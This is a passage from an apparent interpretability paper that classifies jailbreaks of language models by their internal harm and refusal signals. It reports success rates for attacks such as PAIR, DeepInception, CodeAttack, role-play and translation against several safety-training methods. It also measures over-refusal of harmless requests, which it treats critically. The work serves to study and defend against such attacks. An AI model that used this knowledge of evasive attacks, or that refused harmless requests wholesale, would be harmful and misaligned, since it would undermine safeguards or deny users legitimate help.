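
$$\text{score} = \big(1-|\cos(h_p, f_p)|\big)\big(1-|\cos(h_a, f_a)|\big)\,|\cos(h_p,h_a)|\,|\cos(f_p,f_a)|$$

Here $h$ is the harmfulness direction, $f$ is the refusal direction, and the subscripts $p$ and $a$ stand for the prompt and the answer. The score is high in layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ and each changes little from prompt to answer. The layers chosen with this score were 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5 7B.

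A fixed rule like this stops researchers from picking whichever layer gives the clearest groups, but this one favours layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct. At layer 12 of Llama, the two directions largely overlap, so a map that uses them as separate axes has little meaning there.

The harmfulness scores are more stable across layers. In Llama, prompts with the DAN persona scored high from layer 12 to layer 28. Prompts from the rewriting attack PAIR scored negative at nearly every layer, and those from the programming-task attack CodeAttack scored near zero throughout.

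*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found a much larger change between layers in Llama 2 7B. The study plotted 150 prompts of each kind along the two directions of greatest variation. Successful jailbreaks looked like harmless requests at layer 5 but occupied the same region as harmful ones by layer 15. Someone classifying them by the nearest cluster would conclude from layer 5 that the model had not detected the harm, but from layer 15 that it had.

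The later layer is probably the better guide, since the model has processed the request further by then. But two directions capture only part of an activation, and the plot doesn't show whether the later grouping reflects harm or some other property these prompts share.

Chowdhury and colleagues saw the same role-play pattern in three model families, but results for translation are less consistent across models. Ivanova used the same silhouette score as Wang and colleagues to measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separated in Qwen2.5 14B.

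| Language | Silhouette score in Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| English | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 |

Yoruba is poorly separated here. Wang and colleagues gave it a score of 0.288 in the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, higher than German, Thai or Chinese. The two studies measured different layers, so the models may differ less than their scores do. A classification based on this measure would still place Yoruba differently in two closely related models.

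### Whether groups predict the effect of training

Chua and colleagues took a first look at the fourth premise by comparing their method with several existing kinds of safety training. One teaches the model to imitate refusals, another teaches it to prefer safer answers, and a third, called circuit breakers, pushes the activations for harmful requests away from their usual values. The table gives attack success rates, from 0 to 1. The PAIR and PAP attacks rewrite the request, and DeepInception puts it inside nested fiction.

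| Model | Training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal examples | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preferences | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 0.117 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.277 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.417 |
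| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal examples | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.090 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Preferences | 0.345 | 0.397 | 0.157 | 0.397 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Circuit breakers | 0.515 | 0.483 | 0.647 | 0.392 |

Refusal examples made both models much safer against the first three attacks and somewhat less safe against CodeAttack. This fits the map, where CodeAttack prompts lie close to harmless ones. But a person would also separate a programming task from rewrites and fiction without looking at activations, so the result doesn't favour either kind of classification. The map also covers only two of these four attacks, PAIR and CodeAttack.

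DeepInception is harder to classify. In Qwen, training on refusal examples cut its success rate by 86%, the largest proportional drop among the four attacks. Circuit breakers barely changed that rate but cut the rates for PAIR and PAP by about a third. To predict both results, a grouping has to account for the training method.

Some of the apparent improvement also comes from indiscriminate refusal. Training on refusal examples raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 10.9% to 23.9%, and preference training raised it to 48.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run. More importantly, nobody in this comparison tested whether training a model on one kind of jailbreak helps against another, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

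### Grouping by stage of failure

One way to classify shifts is by which step between request and refusal fails. The model has to read the request, recognise the harm and refuse because of it. The scheme below has a group for failures at each step, and a fourth for refusals that no longer depend on harm.

| Group | Can the model restate the request? | Does a harm signal separate unseen matched requests? | What the model does | Likely repair |
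|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | No | No | Gives nonsense or refuses | None yet, but test again when the model learns to read this form |
| Read, harm not recognised | Yes | No | Answers harmful requests | Train on harmful and harmless requests in this form |
| Recognised, not refused | Yes | Yes | Answers harmful requests | Strengthen the link from harm to refusal |
| Refused regardless of harm | Yes | Either | Refuses both kinds | Teach the model to answer harmless requests in this form |

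If the model reads the requests, refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, there is no failure to classify.

Researchers should apply the tests in order, because a model that can't read a request may also refuse it whether or not it is harmful. The last group doesn't show whether the model recognizes harm, because a general push towards refusal can mask an intact harm signal.

A single label will often be too simple. In four lower-resource languages, for example, models understood fewer than half of the requests. The requests they did not understand belong in the first group, but the rest may belong in another. Reporting the share of requests in each group would avoid assigning an entire language to one of them.

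The table places five cases, with one row for each combination of change and model.

| Case | Model | Group | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into five Indian languages | Sarvam-30B | Recognised, not refused | Fairly high |
| Translation into Amharic | Qwen2.5 7B | Any of the first three | Very low |
| Look-alike letters inside a template | Llama 3.1 8B | Refused regardless of harm | High for the behaviour, but harm recognition is unknown |
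| Persuasive rewriting | Llama 2 7B | Mostly read, harm not recognised | Low |
| Role-play template | Three model families | Recognised, not refused | Moderate |

The placement of role-play is based on work by Chowdhury and colleagues, who measured how much of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained at the words of the request and at the template tokens that introduce the reply. When role-play succeeded, the contrast stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply. Where they could compare the two outcomes, the contrast there was weaker when role-play had reversed a refusal than when the model still refused. Adding back the lost part of the contrast at the start of the reply restored refusals.

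This suggests that information about harm reaches the model but influences its answer less. However, the role-play does not change the words of the request, and a harmful request differs from its harmless partner in some of those words. Part of the contrast would therefore remain at the request even if the model no longer judged the request harmful. Running the reply inversion task inside the role-play would test that judgement directly.

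The persuasive case is less certain. Latent Guard missed most of the persuasive prompts that succeeded against Llama 2, but some of the rewrites had made the request less harmful, so a low score isn't always a failure of detection.

*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) offers another candidate for the second group. It made benign versions of harmful AdvBench requests and applied the same jailbreak methods to both. Probes separated the two kinds less well than they did without the jailbreaks. However, the probes read the last token of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations mainly encode refusal. The result could therefore mean that the model did not detect the harm, or that it detected the harm but was no longer about to refuse.

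The same change can also belong to different groups in different models. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Mistral 7B couldn't read requests written in bold mathematical letters, so they belong in the first group. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the harmless requests as well as the harmful ones, which puts many of the requests in the last group. Qwen2.5 7B hardly failed, while Tülu 3 8B mainly failed by not refusing harmful requests. Only measuring Tülu's harm signal could show which of the two middle groups those requests belong in.

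With look-alike letters, most of Llama's loss came from the template around the text, while nearly all of Qwen's came from the characters, so the part of the prompt that needs classifying can also differ between models.

### Grouping by a similarity matrix

The stage scheme assumes that reading, recognising and refusing are the right steps to look for. A similarity matrix makes no such assumption. Let $r$ be the difference between the average activations for plain harmful and plain harmless requests, and let $\delta_j$ be the same difference after change $j$. The effect of the change on the contrast, and the similarity between two such effects, are

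$$d_j = \delta_j - r, \qquad S_{ij} = \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Each contrast subtracts the harmless requests, so anything the change does equally to harmful and harmless requests cancels out. At the start of the reply, $-d_j$ is the vector that Chowdhury and colleagues added to restore refusals. Adding the vector from one axis to requests on another would test whether high similarity between the vectors affects behaviour.

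The matrix could reveal unexpected groups, such as two changes that disturb the harm signal in the same unusual way. But it could also group together failures that call for different repairs. The contrast may vanish because the model can't read a request, or because it reads the request but doesn't recognise the harm. In both cases $\delta_j = 0$ and $d_j = -r$, so their similarity would be 1. The matrix therefore needs a comprehension test alongside it to tell them apart.

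The groups also depend on the similarity cut-off chosen. Most of the jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues compared had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.3 would put nearly all the types in one group, while a cut-off of 0.7 would leave most of them on their own. If a change barely affects the contrast, $d_j$ is mostly noise, so its similarity to anything else means little.

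### An invented example

In an invented example, a model's activations have three entries, which measure harm, refusal and the form of the text, in that order. The third entry is positive for unfamiliar words or characters and negative for long passages of English. The model refuses when the second entry is above 2.

| Form of the request | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (4, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
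| Translated | (4, 1, 6) | (0, 0, 6) |
| Encoded | (1, 1, 6) | (0, 0, 6) |
| Role-play | (4, 1, −6) | (0, 0, −6) |

The model answers all three changed requests. An experimenter could compare how each change moves the harmful request, as Ball and colleagues did. Translation moves it by (0, −3, 6), encoding by (−3, −3, 6) and role-play by (0, −3, −6). The third entry is the largest in each vector, and translation and encoding share the same value there, so they look alike.

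Another experimenter could compare the changes in contrast. The third entry then cancels, leaving (−3, −3, 0) for encoding and (0, −3, 0) for both translation and role-play, which no longer differ.

The layer matters too. Suppose that at an earlier layer the model hasn't yet worked out the translation. The contrast there is (4, 1, 0) for plain requests, (1, 1, 0) for translated and encoded ones, and (4, 0, 0) for role-play, so the change in contrast is (−3, 0, 0) for translation and encoding and (0, −1, 0) for role-play. The table shows the cosine similarities under all three choices.

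| Pair | Movement of harmful requests, late layer | Change in contrast, late layer | Change in contrast, early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and encoding | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Translation and role-play | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoding and role-play | −0.55 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the first and last columns group translation with encoding, and the middle column groups translation with role-play. With a cut-off of 0.7, the middle column would group all three changes together. The stage scheme, applied at the late layer, agrees with the middle column at 0.8, because the model recognises the harm in the translated and role-play requests without refusing them but mostly misses it in the encoded one.

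### A test of the proposal

A fair test would fix the layer, measure and cut-off before looking at the outcome. Researchers could draw 20 shift axes from several human-made categories, use eight to choose the settings that give the most stable groups, and keep the other 12 for the test.

Every harmful request would need a harmless counterpart of similar length on the same topic, and both would go through the same change. No form of a test request could appear in the data used to compute a direction. Every prompt would end with the same neutral sentence, so that the final token couldn't create a difference. The researchers would then group the 12 axes by stage of failure and by similarity matrix in at least four models from different families.

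The first part of the test is whether the groups are stable. Researchers could build them twice in each model, from separate halves of the requests, and repeat the comparison between neighbouring layers and between models. The Rand index, RI, is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both axes together or by keeping them apart. Some agreement occurs by chance, so the adjusted version subtracts the expected value:

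$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

The adjusted index equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones with the same group sizes. In the invented example, the two late-layer groupings agree on one pair out of three, so RI is 0.33. Random groupings of the same sizes would average an RI of 0.56, so the adjusted index is −0.5.

The second part is whether the groups predict transfer. Researchers would train a fresh copy of each model on one axis at a time, teaching it to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. They would then measure the harm gap on the other 11 axes. If $\Delta_j$ is the gap on axis $j$ before training and $\Delta_j^{(i)}$ is the gap after training on axis $i$, the transfer is

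$$T_{ij} = \Delta_j^{(i)} - \Delta_j$$

Using the harm gap prevents a model that learns to refuse everything from counting as a success. A useful classification should have higher average transfer within groups than between them. With 12 axes, four models and three repeats, the experiment needs 144 training runs and produces 1,584 transfer values. Because each axis appears in many of these values, they aren't independent, and researchers should judge significance by shuffling the group labels of whole axes. They should also repeat the main comparison with a second training method, because refusal examples and circuit breakers had such different effects on DeepInception.

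The same transfer values would then be used to score the MLCommons categories, the seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* and a grouping based only on similar wording. A grouping with more categories can fit the data more closely by chance, so each comparison should use groupings with the same number of categories, or at least correct for the difference.

The proposal would succeed if internal groups predicted transfer better than all of these alternatives on the 12 test axes. If the groups predicted transfer better within each model but differed between models, they would still help repair a particular model, though they wouldn't work as a general catalogue. If a human-made classification predicted transfer equally well, developers would have no reason to prefer the internal one for this purpose, because the human-made one takes much less work and doesn't require access to activations.
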